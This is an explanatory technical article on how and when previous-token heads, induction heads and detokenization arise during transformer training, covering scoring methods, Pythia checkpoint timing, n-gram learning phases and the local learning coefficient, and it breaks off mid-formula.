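# When previous-token heads and detokenization emerge during language model training

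## Previous-token heads, induction heads and detokenization, and how their appearance is dated

Early in training, a transformer language model develops a few internal parts that researchers can find and follow. Previous-token heads carry information from each token to the next. Induction heads continue a passage that repeats something from earlier in the same text. Detokenization combines the pieces of a split word into a representation of the whole word. The order in which these parts appear bears on whether the later ones depend on the earlier ones. Researchers have dated some of them, but each date is only as reliable as the definition and measurement behind it, and both vary a good deal between studies.

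### Tokens, the residual stream and attention heads

A token is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark that a model processes as one unit, drawn from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000. An embedding matrix, $W_E$, turns each token into a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream at that token's position. Every layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix, $W_U$, turns the vector at each position into one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

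Layers contain attention heads and MLPs (multilayer perceptrons, small feed-forward networks). An MLP works on one position at a time, so it can only use what the residual stream already holds there. Attention heads move information between positions. At each position, a head produces a query vector and compares it with a key vector at every position up to and including its own. It gives better matches more attention, with weights that sum to one, then adds a transformed copy of what it read to the stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that separate pairs of matrices determine where a head reads and what it copies.

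### Predicting from one token takes no attention

It is easy to assume that a model which predicts "Obama" after "Barack" must have a head that relates neighbouring words. It doesn't need one. "Barack" is the current token, so its vector is already in the residual stream at the position where the prediction happens. Strip out every layer and what remains is a product of two matrices,

$$T = W_U W_E,$$

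which maps each token straight to a set of logits. The best such a model can do, as Elhage and colleagues point out, is to approximate the bigram log-likelihood. The column of $T$ for a token $a$ should hold, up to a constant, $\log P(b \mid a)$ for every $b$, where $P$ reflects how often $b$ follows $a$ in the training corpus. With 50,000 tokens that table has 2.5 billion entries, and $T$ has to squeeze it through the much smaller width of the residual stream, so the fit is never exact. The same product survives in every full-size transformer as a direct path from input to output, where it often covers the bigrams that no general rule of grammar would predict.

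Some models save parameters by using one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, with $W_U$ the transpose of $W_E$. The product is then symmetric, so it raises the logit of "Barack" after "Obama" exactly as much as that of "Obama" after "Barack". An MLP can break the symmetry without attention. The Pythia suite of open models, the source of much of the evidence on training order, doesn't have this problem because its models use separate embedding and unembedding matrices (Biderman, Schoelkopf et al., 2023).

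A model can match corpus bigrams fairly well while all its attention heads are close to random, so a loss that has fallen to the bigram level is not evidence that previous-token heads have formed.

A previous-token head becomes useful when the current token is not enough to predict the next one. The word "mind" is unlikely after "in" alone but very likely after "keep in", and a head that reads "keep" from the position of "in" gives the model the information to distinguish these cases. By itself, though, the head only adds logits that depend on "keep" to those that depend on "in". Elhage and colleagues found an error in their one-layer models that comes from this kind of limitation. A head that raises the probability of both "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" must also raise that of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", because what it copies depends only on the token it reads from. Responding to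 the particular pair of tokens takes a further, nonlinear step, and an MLP is the obvious place for it.

The other use for a previous-token head is matching repeated text. Both uses give a reason to expect such heads after most bigram learning, since a model can learn bigrams with simpler mechanisms. But this argument is only about what reduces the loss, so it doesn't establish when the heads form. A head could form while the model's bigram predictions are still improving.

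### The induction circuit on a five-token text

Suppose the text so far is "grey heron landed ; grey", with each item a single token. A good guess for the next token is "heron", because "heron" followed "grey" last time. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes a circuit of two heads, in different layers, that makes this guess. The table shows what the first head writes at each position.

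| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds to the residual stream | Match with the query "grey" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | grey | nothing (no earlier token) | no |
| 2 | heron | "the token before this was *grey*" | yes |
| 3 | landed | "the token before this was *heron*" | no |
| 4 | ; | "the token before this was *landed*" | no |
| 5 | grey | "the token before this was *;*" | no |

After the previous-token head writes its output, the residual stream at position 2 encodes two tokens in separate sets of directions. The token-identity directions encode the token at that position, "heron", and the previous-token directions encode the one before it, "grey".

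The induction head, in a later layer, builds its query at position 5 from the token-identity information there, which is "grey". It builds its keys from the previous-token information at every position. The query matches only the key at position 2, so the head attends to that position. It then copies the token-identity information from there, which raises the logit of "heron".

In symbols, the attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is roughly

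$$s_{ij} \approx e(t_i)^{\top}\, W\, e(t_{j-1}),$$

where $e(t)$ is the embedding of token $t$ and $W$ is a matrix that gives a high value when its two arguments are the same token. The trick lies in the subscript $j-1$: the keys have moved one place along. The attended token's own identity hardly matters for finding it, and matters a great deal for what the head copies.

An induction circuit needs at least two layers in a standard transformer. A head in the first layer computes its score from only the tokens at $i$ and $j$, so a later head can use what came before $j$ only if an earlier head has copied that information to $j$. The circuit stores no table of word pairs and works for any two tokens, including a pair that never occurred together in the corpus.

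In the small models studied, previous-token heads do very nearly what their name suggests, while induction heads do more than the textbook rule describes. In the two-layer model analysed by Elhage and colleagues, the first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, but also somewhat to the present token and the one two places back. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, in a comment printed with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, reported a more direct test on small attention-only models. His team replaced a head's actual attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the head's contribution to the loss survived. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, attending to exact matches (and to the first token otherwise) recovered about 65%, and letting it match two preceding tokens added another 10%.

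The circuit seems to require previous-token heads to form before induction heads, but a weak previous-token head already gives an induction head a weak signal, so the two could strengthen together. Some models also have another route that doesn't involve a previous-token head. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence in GPT-2 of induction heads that work by position. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head then moves one place forward from there. This route requires position information in the residual stream. Pythia's rotary position embeddings do not put it there, so the previous-token route is the one to expect in Pythia.

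### Words that arrive in pieces

Tokenizers usually attach a space to the front of a word. Elhage and colleagues give the example of " Ralph", which is one token with its leading space. At the start of a paragraph or after an opening quotation mark, there is no space and the name splits into "R" and "alph", so the model receives the same name in two different forms.

Detokenization makes up for this. At the position of "alph", the last piece, the model forms one representation of "Ralph" that later layers can use. Evidence from finished models suggests that most of this happens in the early layers. Information from "R" must reach "alph", and a previous-token head can naturally carry it. But the head doesn't combine the two pieces. It leaves "this is *alph*" and "the one before was *R*" separate in the residual stream, just as it did with "heron" and "grey". Evidence that the model combines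 them would be a multi-token feature, meaning a neuron or direction that responds to "R" followed by "alph" but to neither alone.

A model can learn to predict the second piece of a split word without building a representation of the whole word. "R" followed by "alph" is a bigram in the corpus, which the matrix product can learn. Elhage and colleagues also found heads in one-layer models that, at the token "R", attend back to an earlier " Ralph" and make "alph" more likely. A model's accuracy on second pieces can therefore rise before any detokenization exists, and so can its previous-token scores. Dating detokenization directly requires examining what the model represents at the last piece of the word at each checkpoint, which few people have done.

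### Corpus counts and counts within one context

The words "unigram" and "bigram" each have two uses in this literature. A corpus bigram is a fact about the training data, such as how often "Dursley" follows "Mrs" over billions of tokens. The model stores such facts in its weights, which do not change while it processes a text. An in-context bigram count comes only from the text being processed. If that text has so far contained "Mrs Dursley" twice and no other "Mrs", the in-context count after "Mrs" is two for "Dursley" and zero for everything else, regardless of the corpus.

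Olsson and colleagues compared a model's predictions before and after its induction heads formed, using the opening paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. After the heads formed, the model was worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", which comes after two instances of "Mrs Dursley". A model that relies on in-context counts would be expected to make this mistake.

These statistics also require different machinery. A model can use corpus unigrams without any information about the current token, and corpus bigrams with only the current token. In-context unigram counts (how often each token has occurred in this text) require attention, but one head that spreads its attention evenly and copies the tokens it attends to is enough. In-context bigram counts require something like the induction circuit.

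Claims about whether bigrams or induction heads come first depend on which kind of bigram is meant. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) describes an experiment by Edelman and colleagues (2024) on artificial sequences of a few symbols. The experimenters kept redrawing the probabilities with which one symbol follows another, so the model had no lasting bigram table to learn and reached the "bigram" solution by forming induction heads. In a model of ordinary text, "bigram" normally refers to the bigram statistics of the corpus, which the model can learn without attention heads. The statements "bigrams come before induction heads" and "induction heads are how the model gets to bigrams" can therefore both be true.

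### From a score to a date

A head becomes an induction head as its attention shifts by degrees, sometimes quickly, rather than at one particular step. To date this change, researchers score every head at a series of checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at known points in training), pick a threshold, and report the first checkpoint at which a head's score exceeds it.

For the previous-token score, Olsson and colleagues run the model on text from the training distribution and average the attention that each token $i$ pays to token $i-1$. For the prefix-matching score, which picks out induction heads, they take 25 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common ones, and repeat the sequence four times. The score is the average attention from each token to whatever followed that same token in earlier repeats. Aoyama and colleagues use a sequence $x$ of 50 random tokens that occurs twice,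 and write the score as

$$\mathrm{PS} = \frac{1}{|x|} \sum_{i=|x|+1}^{2|x|} \alpha\left(x_i,\; x_{i-(|x|-1)}\right),$$

with $\alpha$ the attention weight. Position 51 holds the same token as position 1, and the formula picks out the attention from position 51 to position 2, which is where the answer is. Random tokens serve a purpose here. They exclude a head that merely attends to words which would plausibly come next in ordinary English.

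Both scores measure only where a head attends, not what effect that has. Olsson and colleagues therefore also require an induction head to *copy*, which they score separately from −1 to 1 by how much the head raises the logit of the token it attends to. Heads with similar prefix-matching scores can differ widely in copying. In their 13-billion-parameter model, one head scored 0.75 on prefix matching and 0.89 on copying, while another scored 0.85 and only 0.20. Later work often drops the copying test. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) does so on the grounds that a high prefix-matching score is specific enough to induction heads, and Aoyama and colleagues use only prefix matching because their other measure of heads correlated closely with it.

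Scores with the same name can also measure different quantities. The induction score in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) is averaged over 1,000 random sequences and normalised by total attention, while the 2024 work averaged over five sequences and did not normalise. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) instead divides attention to the target position by a baseline for the other positions. A head counts towards the induction circuit at 50 times the baseline and towards the previous-token circuit at 100 times. If the baseline is an even share over about 250 positions, those thresholds are roughly 0.2 and 0.4 of a head's attention. A previous-token head would then be dated later than an induction head even if the two developed identically over training.

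The date assigned to a head depends on the threshold chosen. Suppose, as an invented example, that a head in a Pythia model scores 0.03 at step 256, 0.15 at step 512, 0.45 at step 1,000 and 0.75 at step 2,000. A threshold of 0.1 dates it to step 512, 0.3 to step 1,000 and 0.5 to step 2,000, so the same curve gives dates about a factor of four apart. These thresholds are realistic, since the 2024 work on pattern matching used 0.3 to describe Llama-3-8B, in which about 3% of heads reached that level and a few scored as high as 0.98. Aoyama and colleagues avoid thresholds by fitting a series of straight segments to the curve and taking the first bend as the date. That bend marks the start of the rise, so this method will tend to give an earlier date than a threshold set partway up.

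A more serious problem, which no choice of threshold solves, is that a head may show the right attention pattern before that pattern affects the model's performance. *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads* (2026) combines attention measures with ablation, removing heads to check whether the model gets worse. At Pythia step 512, the previous-token heads had high selectivity "yet no function". Heads that attend to the first token of a text showed the opposite mismatch, since removing them harmed the model while their attention pattern was still far from formed. The explanation for the previous-token result is unresolved because the amount of training, the type of head and the architecture all varied together. Still, attention measures alone only date the pattern, and the function could emerge earlier or later.

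### Steps, tokens and the gaps between checkpoints

Biderman and colleagues trained every Pythia model on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens per step. They saved the weights at the start, at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and then every 1,000 steps until the end of training.

| Pythia step | Tokens so far | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 134 million | 0.04% |
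| 256 | 537 million | 0.2% |
| 512 | 1.07 billion | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 2.1 billion | 0.7% |
| 2,000 | 4.2 billion | 1.4% |
| 3,000 | 6.3 billion | 2.1% |
| 10,000 | 21 billion | 7% |
| 143,000 | 300 billion | 100% |

(The conversion is worth redoing by hand. Xu lists step 64 at 67 million tokens, half of what the batch size gives.)

An event dated to a checkpoint happened between that checkpoint and the previous one. In Pythia, something that first appears at step 1,000 emerged after step 512, between 1.07 and 2.1 billion tokens. Even the full set of Pythia checkpoints therefore dates early events only to within a factor of about two. Later in training, the thousand-step spacing is small relative to the number of steps completed, so this uncertainty hardly matters.

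Few studies use the full set, since scoring every head at 154 checkpoints takes a lot of compute. Xu's selection for Pythia 1B goes from step 512 straight to step 3,000. With a threshold of 0.3, the invented head from the example above would now be dated to 6.3 billion tokens, three times the earlier figure for the same head. Wide gaps distort the order of events more than the dates. If a previous-token head crossed its threshold at step 600 and an induction head crossed at step 2,500, both would first appear at step 3,000, as if they had emerged together. Olsson and colleagues had 200 evenly spaced snapshots of each small model, about 50 million tokens apart, but only 14 or 15 of each large one, at steps that doubled each time. They note that this makes the shape of the large models' curves harder to judge.

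Other model families' first public checkpoints come too late to date when these heads appear. The first public checkpoint of OLMo 1B in Xu's selection comes at about 2 billion tokens, and that of OLMoE, a related mixture-of-experts model, at 20 billion. Aoyama and colleagues did not use OLMo because its first checkpoint, which they put at 4 billion tokens, probably comes after induction heads have formed. When the earliest checkpoint already shows the behaviour, it gives only an upper bound on when the behaviour appeared. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), for example, both OLMo-2 models could already copy a repeated label at the first checkpoints tested, after 21 and 42 billion tokens, and the ability could have appeared much earlier.

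Comparisons between models bring in the choice of unit. Aoyama and colleagues trained small models with many batch sizes $B$ (in sequences) and context lengths $C$ (in tokens), and fitted the number of steps $U$ and the number of tokens $N$ at which induction heads begin to form:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad N = U B C = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38}.$$

By this formula, doubling the batch size means induction heads start to form after about 23% fewer steps but about 55% more tokens. The order in which two models form them can therefore differ between steps and tokens. For Pythia's batch size and context length, the formula gives a start near step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens, between the public checkpoints at steps 256 and 512.

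## Comparing a model's predictions with unigram and bigram statistics

Some studies of early training compare a model's next-token probabilities at each checkpoint with those computed from unigram and bigram counts in the corpus, without examining attention heads. The order in which models come to match these statistics is the same across model sizes, random seeds and architectures, which makes it the best-replicated result about early training. But this result describes only the models' predictions, and previous-token heads are one of several mechanisms that could produce it.

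### KL divergence and the entropy floor

Let $q$ be the next-token distribution that corpus counts give and $p$ the model's distribution. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between them is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \log_2 \frac{q(x)}{p(x)}.$$

The KL divergence is the average number of extra bits per token needed to encode tokens using $p$ when they come from $q$. It is zero only when the two distributions assign the same probability to every token. In a unigram comparison, $q$ is the same at every position, but in a bigram comparison it depends on the current token, so researchers average the divergence over many positions.

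The divergence is closely related to the loss. On text generated from $q$, a model's expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[-\log_2 p(x)\right] = H(q) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p),$$

where $H(q)$ is the entropy of $q$. Since the divergence is never negative, the entropy is a floor, and no model can average a lower loss on such text. The two floors are

$$H_1 = -\sum_a P(a)\log_2 P(a), \qquad H_2 = -\sum_a P(a) \sum_b P(b \mid a) \log_2 P(b \mid a).$$

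Ordinary text has more structure than either distribution, so a good model's loss on it falls below both. There, $H_1$ is the best loss available to a model that ignores the context completely, and $H_2$ is the best available to one that uses only the current token. For the Pile, the training corpus of the Pythia models, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, put the floors at 2.89 bits per byte for unigrams and 2.04 for bigrams. (Bits per byte is the loss divided by the length of the text in bytes instead of tokens.)

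### A language with four tokens

Take an invented language with the tokens "the", "dog", "cat" and "hen", in which the next token depends only on the current one.

| Current token | P(the) | P(dog) | P(cat) | P(hen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.225 |
| dog, cat or hen | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| *Overall frequency* | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

An untrained model gives each token a probability of about a quarter, so its loss is $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits. Once it has learned the overall frequencies, its loss is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 2 + 2 \times 0.125 \times 3 = 1.75$ bits. When it predicts from the bigram table, its loss is 1.82 bits after "the" and 0.62 bits after an animal. Each case occurs half the time, so the average loss is 1.22 bits.

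| Model's predictions | Loss on the language (bits) | KL from unigram | KL from bigram | Loss on text with tokens drawn independently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2.00 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 2.00 |
| Unigram | 1.75 | 0 | 0.53 | 1.75 |
| Bigram | 1.22 | 0.74 | 0 | 2.49 |

The loss on the language falls at every stage. The divergence from the unigram distribution falls to zero and then rises to about three times its starting value, because the predictions of a model that has learned bigrams differ considerably from the overall frequencies. The last column measures the same departure as the loss on tokens drawn independently at their overall frequencies. The bigram model does worse on these tokens than a uniform guess because it still predicts an animal after "the".

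The stage can't be identified from the loss alone. A model that gives one-sixth weight to the bigram table and five-sixths to a uniform guess also has a loss of 1.75 bits, but its average KL divergence from the unigram distribution is 0.19 bits. A model whose loss falls past the unigram floor may therefore never have made unigram predictions.

### Pythia on text sampled from n-gram models

Belrose and colleagues tested the idea that neural networks learn simple statistics of their data before complicated ones. The simple statistics were the averages and correlations of pixel values for image classifiers, and n-grams for language models. The researchers counted token unigrams and bigrams across the Pile and used the counts to generate text. The unigram generator draws each token independently, while the bigram generator draws each token based on the previous one. Both have maximum entropy,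 meaning the text has the required frequencies and is otherwise as random as possible. Bigram text contains "Barack Obama" about as often as the corpus does, but it doesn't form sentences.

They then measured the loss of Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at checkpoints throughout training, on 4,096 such sequences of 2,049 tokens each. They also made 3-gram and 4-gram text using counts from a subset of the corpus.

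On unigram and bigram text, the loss reached a trough between steps 64 and 256 (134 to 537 million tokens), rose until about step 1,000, and then fell again. The unigram trough came earlier than the bigram trough and at a higher loss. The 3-gram and 4-gram losses did not rise in this way, though the 3-gram loss levelled off at about the same point. At a trough, the model's predictions are closest to the n-gram distribution on that text, but they may not match it exactly. The difference between the model's loss and the lowest possible loss is the KL divergence between the two distributions.

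The rise after the trough is what we would expect from the four-token example if the model has learned longer patterns. The second fall needs another explanation, and Belrose and colleagues suggest in-context learning, in which the model adapts to the odd text as it reads. To check this, they plotted Pythia-12B's loss by position in the sequence at six checkpoints. Early in training, the loss was the same at every position. By step 1,000, it fell somewhat over the course of unigram sequences, but it fell over bigram sequences only after step 8,000, or about 17 billion tokens. They describe this evidence as correlational, and the timing doesn't match closely, since the bigram curves for the suite turn down well before step 8,000.

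Step 8,000 is also a poor estimate of when induction heads emerge. In bigram text, a pair that has already occurred is no more likely to occur again than its corpus frequency implies, so copying it gains the model little. The model would predict this text better if it stopped relying on any structure beyond pairs, which is probably a different ability from continuing a repeated passage. The formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted also implies that induction heads start to form in Pythia much earlier, near step 390.

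All of the early movement in these curves happens during warmup, the first part of training, when Pythia's learning rate rises from a small value. The apparent phases could therefore be a product of the learning-rate schedule. To test this, Belrose and colleagues trained versions of Pythia 14M and 70M with a warmup of 14,300 steps, a tenth of the full run. The longer warmup had no consistent effect on the overall shape of the curves, and changing the random seed made very little difference in the four model sizes with several runs. These results are good evidence for the order of the phases but weaker evidence for particular step numbers, since a curve can keep its shape and still shift to earlier or later steps, and nobody tested the longer warmup on the larger models.

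Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) found similar timing with a different comparison in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. They measured the KL divergence between Pythia models that differed only in their seed, using five seeds at each of five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters. Until about step 16, the models' predictions stayed close to uniform. Between steps 16 and 256, they moved to the unigram distribution, and models with different seeds became much more alike. Between steps 256 and 2,000, the predictions moved away from that distribution, and the models diverged even though every model's loss kept falling. After step 2,000, larger models slowly converged again, while scores for in-context learning rose.

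Fehlauer and colleagues say that models begin to use context in the third of these periods. Their "context" includes the current token, so some of this change could be bigram learning, which doesn't require attention heads. They also warn that warmup may have introduced artefacts, and suspect that small learning rates explain why so little changes in the first 16 steps.

### Models without attention go through the same phases

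Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) made the widest comparison in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, analysing 1,418 combinations of model, seed and checkpoint. They trained 18 of the models themselves, called Parc (for "parallel architecture"), so that three architectures would get the same text in the same order.

| Models | Type | Parameters | Seeds | Tokens per step | Checkpoints |
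|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, smaller | Transformer | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | 10 each | 2M | 20, steps 0 to 143,000 |
| Pythia, larger | Transformer | 1B, 1.4B, 2.8B, 6.9B, 12B | 1 each | 2M | 20, steps 0 to 143,000 |
| Open-GPT2 | Transformer | 117M, 345M | 4 each | 0.5M | 19, steps 0 to 400,000 |
| Parc-Pythia | Transformer | 160M | 6 | 0.5M | 10, steps 10 to 4,000 |
| Parc-Mamba | State-space model | 130M | 6 | 0.5M | 10, steps 10 to 4,000 |
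| Parc-RWKV | Recurrent network | 169M | 6 | 0.5M | 10, steps 10 to 4,000 |

Pythia was trained on the Pile and the others on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Mamba and RWKV have no standard attention heads. They carry information forward in a fixed-size state that they update at every token.

Michaelov and colleagues tested the models on 77,999 words in sentences from the web that occurred in neither training corpus. Across these words, they computed the correlation between the model's log-probabilities and those from corpus n-grams, for $n$ from 1 to 5. In every kind of model, the correlation peaked first for unigrams, then for bigrams, then for trigrams and so on. As the correlation with longer n-grams rose, the correlation with shorter ones fell, and it fell further in larger models.

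They also fitted a regression that predicted the model's log-probability from the unigram log-probability, the 5-gram log-probability, and the similarity in meaning between the word and its context. The unigram coefficient rose steeply from about zero, while the 5-gram coefficient dipped slightly below zero. Then the unigram coefficient fell and the 5-gram coefficient rose. After that, both changed slowly, with the unigram coefficient still positive. When the unigram coefficient peaked, the three predictors together explained 86% to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. This share later dropped, but never below 50%.

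The order of the phases was more consistent than their timing. Larger Pythia models generally entered the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two Open-GPT2 models entered them later. Models trained on OpenWebText generally entered the phases in fewer steps than Pythia models, even though each step used only a quarter as many tokens. The phases therefore did not begin at a common step count or token count across model families.

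From step 80 onwards, the predictions of Parc-Pythia, Parc-Mamba and Parc-RWKV correlated with each other at 0.93 or more. The formula from Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads would start to form in Parc-Pythia near step 780, well within the period of comparison. Even if they did form around then, Parc-Pythia's predictions stayed highly correlated with those of Parc-Mamba and Parc-RWKV, which have no attention heads.

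So the order seen in predictions cannot by itself show that previous-token heads have formed. Mamba and RWKV have other ways to use the preceding token. RWKV blends each position's input with the one before, and Mamba applies a short convolution over the last few tokens. The result suggests that different mechanisms can produce the same progression, not that models can do without information about the preceding token.

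It is harder to judge how similar the architectures are, because correlation can be high even when models assign quite different probabilities. Fehlauer and colleagues point out that two unigram models that differ only in how sharply they favour common tokens would correlate almost perfectly. In the four-token language, squaring the unigram probabilities and rescaling them gives 73%, 18%, 4.5% and 4.5%. The new log-probabilities correlate perfectly with the original ones, but the KL divergence is 0.21 bits, nearly as large as for a uniform guess. Word frequencies also vary enormously, so the predictions of any two models that have learned them will correlate a good deal.

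The n-gram estimates use a method called Stupid Backoff. When a five-word sequence never occurs in the corpus, the method drops the earliest word and multiplies the estimate for the remaining four by 0.4. Many "5-gram" probabilities may therefore be scaled versions of shorter ones. Because a rise in the 5-gram correlation can partly reflect better bigram predictions, the successive peaks are better evidence than the rises.

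The Mamba and RWKV models are also small, and their training stopped at about 2 billion tokens, the amount Pythia has seen by step 1,000. Michaelov and colleagues say that, on a strong interpretation of their results, any model trained to predict the next token would inevitably go through these phases, but they leave that question open in their poster on the same work. The results show that the phases don't require attention, but three architectures are too few to establish that they are inevitable.

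### Phases in the geometry of representations

A related result comes from the vectors that models compute internally. Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, took the last-layer vector at the final token of 15,000 text sequences and measured how many directions those vectors effectively use. If $p_i$ is the share of the variance along the $i$-th principal direction, their measure is

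$$\mathrm{RankMe} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right),$$

which equals $k$ when the variance is spread evenly over $k$ directions.

In both Pythia and OLMo models, this number fell quickly during warmup, rose during an "entropy-seeking" phase, and fell again during a "compression-seeking" phase. The study also compared the probabilities that Pythia models of 1 to 12 billion parameters gave to the answers to trivia questions with those from an "∞-gram" model, which uses the longest stretch of preceding text that occurs anywhere in the corpus. The rank correlation between the two sets of probabilities peaked late in the entropy-seeking phase, then levelled off or dipped slightly. The models therefore came to match the corpus's short sequences while the space occupied by their representations was expanding.

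Li and colleagues call their findings primarily correlational, and the expansion is weak evidence of which components produced it. They reproduced all three phases in a toy model with no attention heads, made of two matrices and a softmax. This required only that some tokens be more frequent than others and that the vectors have fewer dimensions than there are tokens. When they removed either condition, the representations expanded and then levelled off.

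### From predictions to mechanism

Predictions can still show that a mechanism must exist by a certain checkpoint. No function of the current token alone can achieve an average loss below the bigram floor on ordinary held-out text. Attention must therefore be supplying useful information from earlier positions by the first checkpoint where a transformer's loss is below that floor. The loss doesn't identify the head responsible, because a head that spreads its attention over the whole text can also lower it by indicating the topic, without favouring the preceding token.

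A more specific test would compare contexts that end in the same token but differ in the one before it, such as "keep in" and "fall in". A model that gives them suitably different predictions has access to the preceding token. The test would still only show when the network as a whole gains this ability, which several heads might provide together.

Predictions also don't reliably show when a head first appears. Comparing outputs would miss heads like those at Pythia step 512, which had the previous-token attention pattern but no function yet. Comparisons that leave out the relevant statistic can also miss heads that do affect predictions. Belrose and colleagues excluded skip-grams, such as "the" followed two places later by "dog", because the counts would have taken too much memory. A single attention head can learn skip-grams, so their plots may have no separate curve for some of the earliest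 useful attention.

A model's weights can provide evidence that its predictions alone do not. In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) looked for a single direction $d$ such that $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U d)$ reproduces the corpus unigram distribution, where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. They found $d$ by least squares, without running the model on any text. Their score is the KL divergence of this softmax output from the unigram distribution, divided by the KL divergence of a uniform distribution from the unigram distribution. A score of 1 means no better than uniform, and 0 means a perfect match. In Pythia models from 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the score started near 1 and fell by a factor of ten within a few hundred training steps.

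This locates the unigram distribution in a particular matrix during roughly the same period when the outputs match it. A larger model gives the fit more coordinates to adjust, and Liu and colleagues note that untrained large models already score slightly better for this reason, but the effect is small compared with the drop during training. The comparable step for previous-token heads is to measure predictions and heads in the same run, as studies of two-layer transformers trained from scratch have done. Ge and colleagues likewise present KL curves alongside the features that a crosscoder tracks through training.

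Output comparisons provide even less evidence about detokenization. Michaelov and colleagues chose test words that were single tokens for every model, so no target was a split word. Belrose and colleagues counted tokens, so their bigrams include pairs such as "R" followed by "alph". A model near the bigram trough, before step 256, may well predict many of these second pieces correctly, but that is bigram learning and doesn't show detokenization.

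## Small transformers trained from scratch on text

Researchers who train their own small models can save checkpoints as often as they like and measure predictions and attention heads in the same run. The best-known early example, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, follows 34 transformers through training. Its main result is the point at which induction heads form. Two later studies, both of one small architecture, also date earlier steps, and their models learn common n-grams before they develop previous-token heads.

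### The bump in the loss curve

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this gap stayed below 0.15 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits) until about 2.5 billion tokens of training. By 5 billion tokens it had grown to roughly 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. Prefix-matching scores rose in the same window, and the loss curve, which otherwise flattens steadily, has a visible bump there.

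One-layer models had no bump, and their loss improved little later in the text. They also had no induction heads, as expected, because the circuit needs two layers. When the researchers mixed the preceding token into every key, which removes the need for a second layer, one-layer models did gain in-context learning. At least in small models, the loss of deeper transformers first diverges from that of a one-layer model at the bump. Before then, the second layer seems to have little effect on the average loss.

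The window did not coincide with any scheduled change in learning rate or weight decay. But apart from a few runs on a different dataset, all the models saw the same tokens in the same order, so the 34 models provide far fewer than 34 independent estimates of when the window occurs. In the large models, the evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning is only correlational. The evidence is stronger in small attention-only models, where removing induction heads at any checkpoint from the start of the bump onwards removed nearly all in-context learning.

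### A small model with 5,000 checkpoints

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the fullest account of what happens before the bump. They trained a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer, no MLPs and about 3.4 million parameters on a filtered part of the Pile. Training ran for 50,000 steps, each on 100 sequences of 1,024 tokens, or 102,400 tokens. They saved the weights every ten steps and did most of their analysis at every hundredth step, or about every 10 million tokens. Pythia's early checkpoints are far coarser.

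The learning rate was constant throughout, so warmup can't explain the stages in this model, as it might in Pythia.

### The local learning coefficient

To divide training into stages, Hoogland and colleagues used the local learning coefficient (LLC), a quantity from a branch of statistics called singular learning theory. It measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights. Take a setting of the weights $w^*$ at a local minimum of the loss, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, so does this volume, approximately as

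$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1},$$

where $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a constant and $m$ is a second geometric quantity that matters much less. When $m = 1$, halving $\epsilon$ divides the volume by $2^{\lambda}$.

With two weights and a loss of $w_1^2 + w_2^2$, the settings within $\epsilon$ of the minimum form a disc of radius $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and area $\pi\epsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. If the second weight enters as $w_2^4$, the region stretches to $\epsilon^{1/4}$ in that direction and $\lambda$ drops to 3/4. If the second weight doesn't affect the loss, $\lambda$ is 1/2. A low LLC therefore means the weights can change in many ways without raising the loss much, and people often treat the LLC as a measure of the model's complexity.

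Nobody can compute this volume for 3 million weights, so the researchers estimated the LLC from a noisy random walk that starts at $w^*$ and stays close to it:

$$\hat{\lambda}(w^*) = n\beta\left[\,\mathbb{E}\left[\ell_n(w)\right] - \ell_n(w^*)\right].$$

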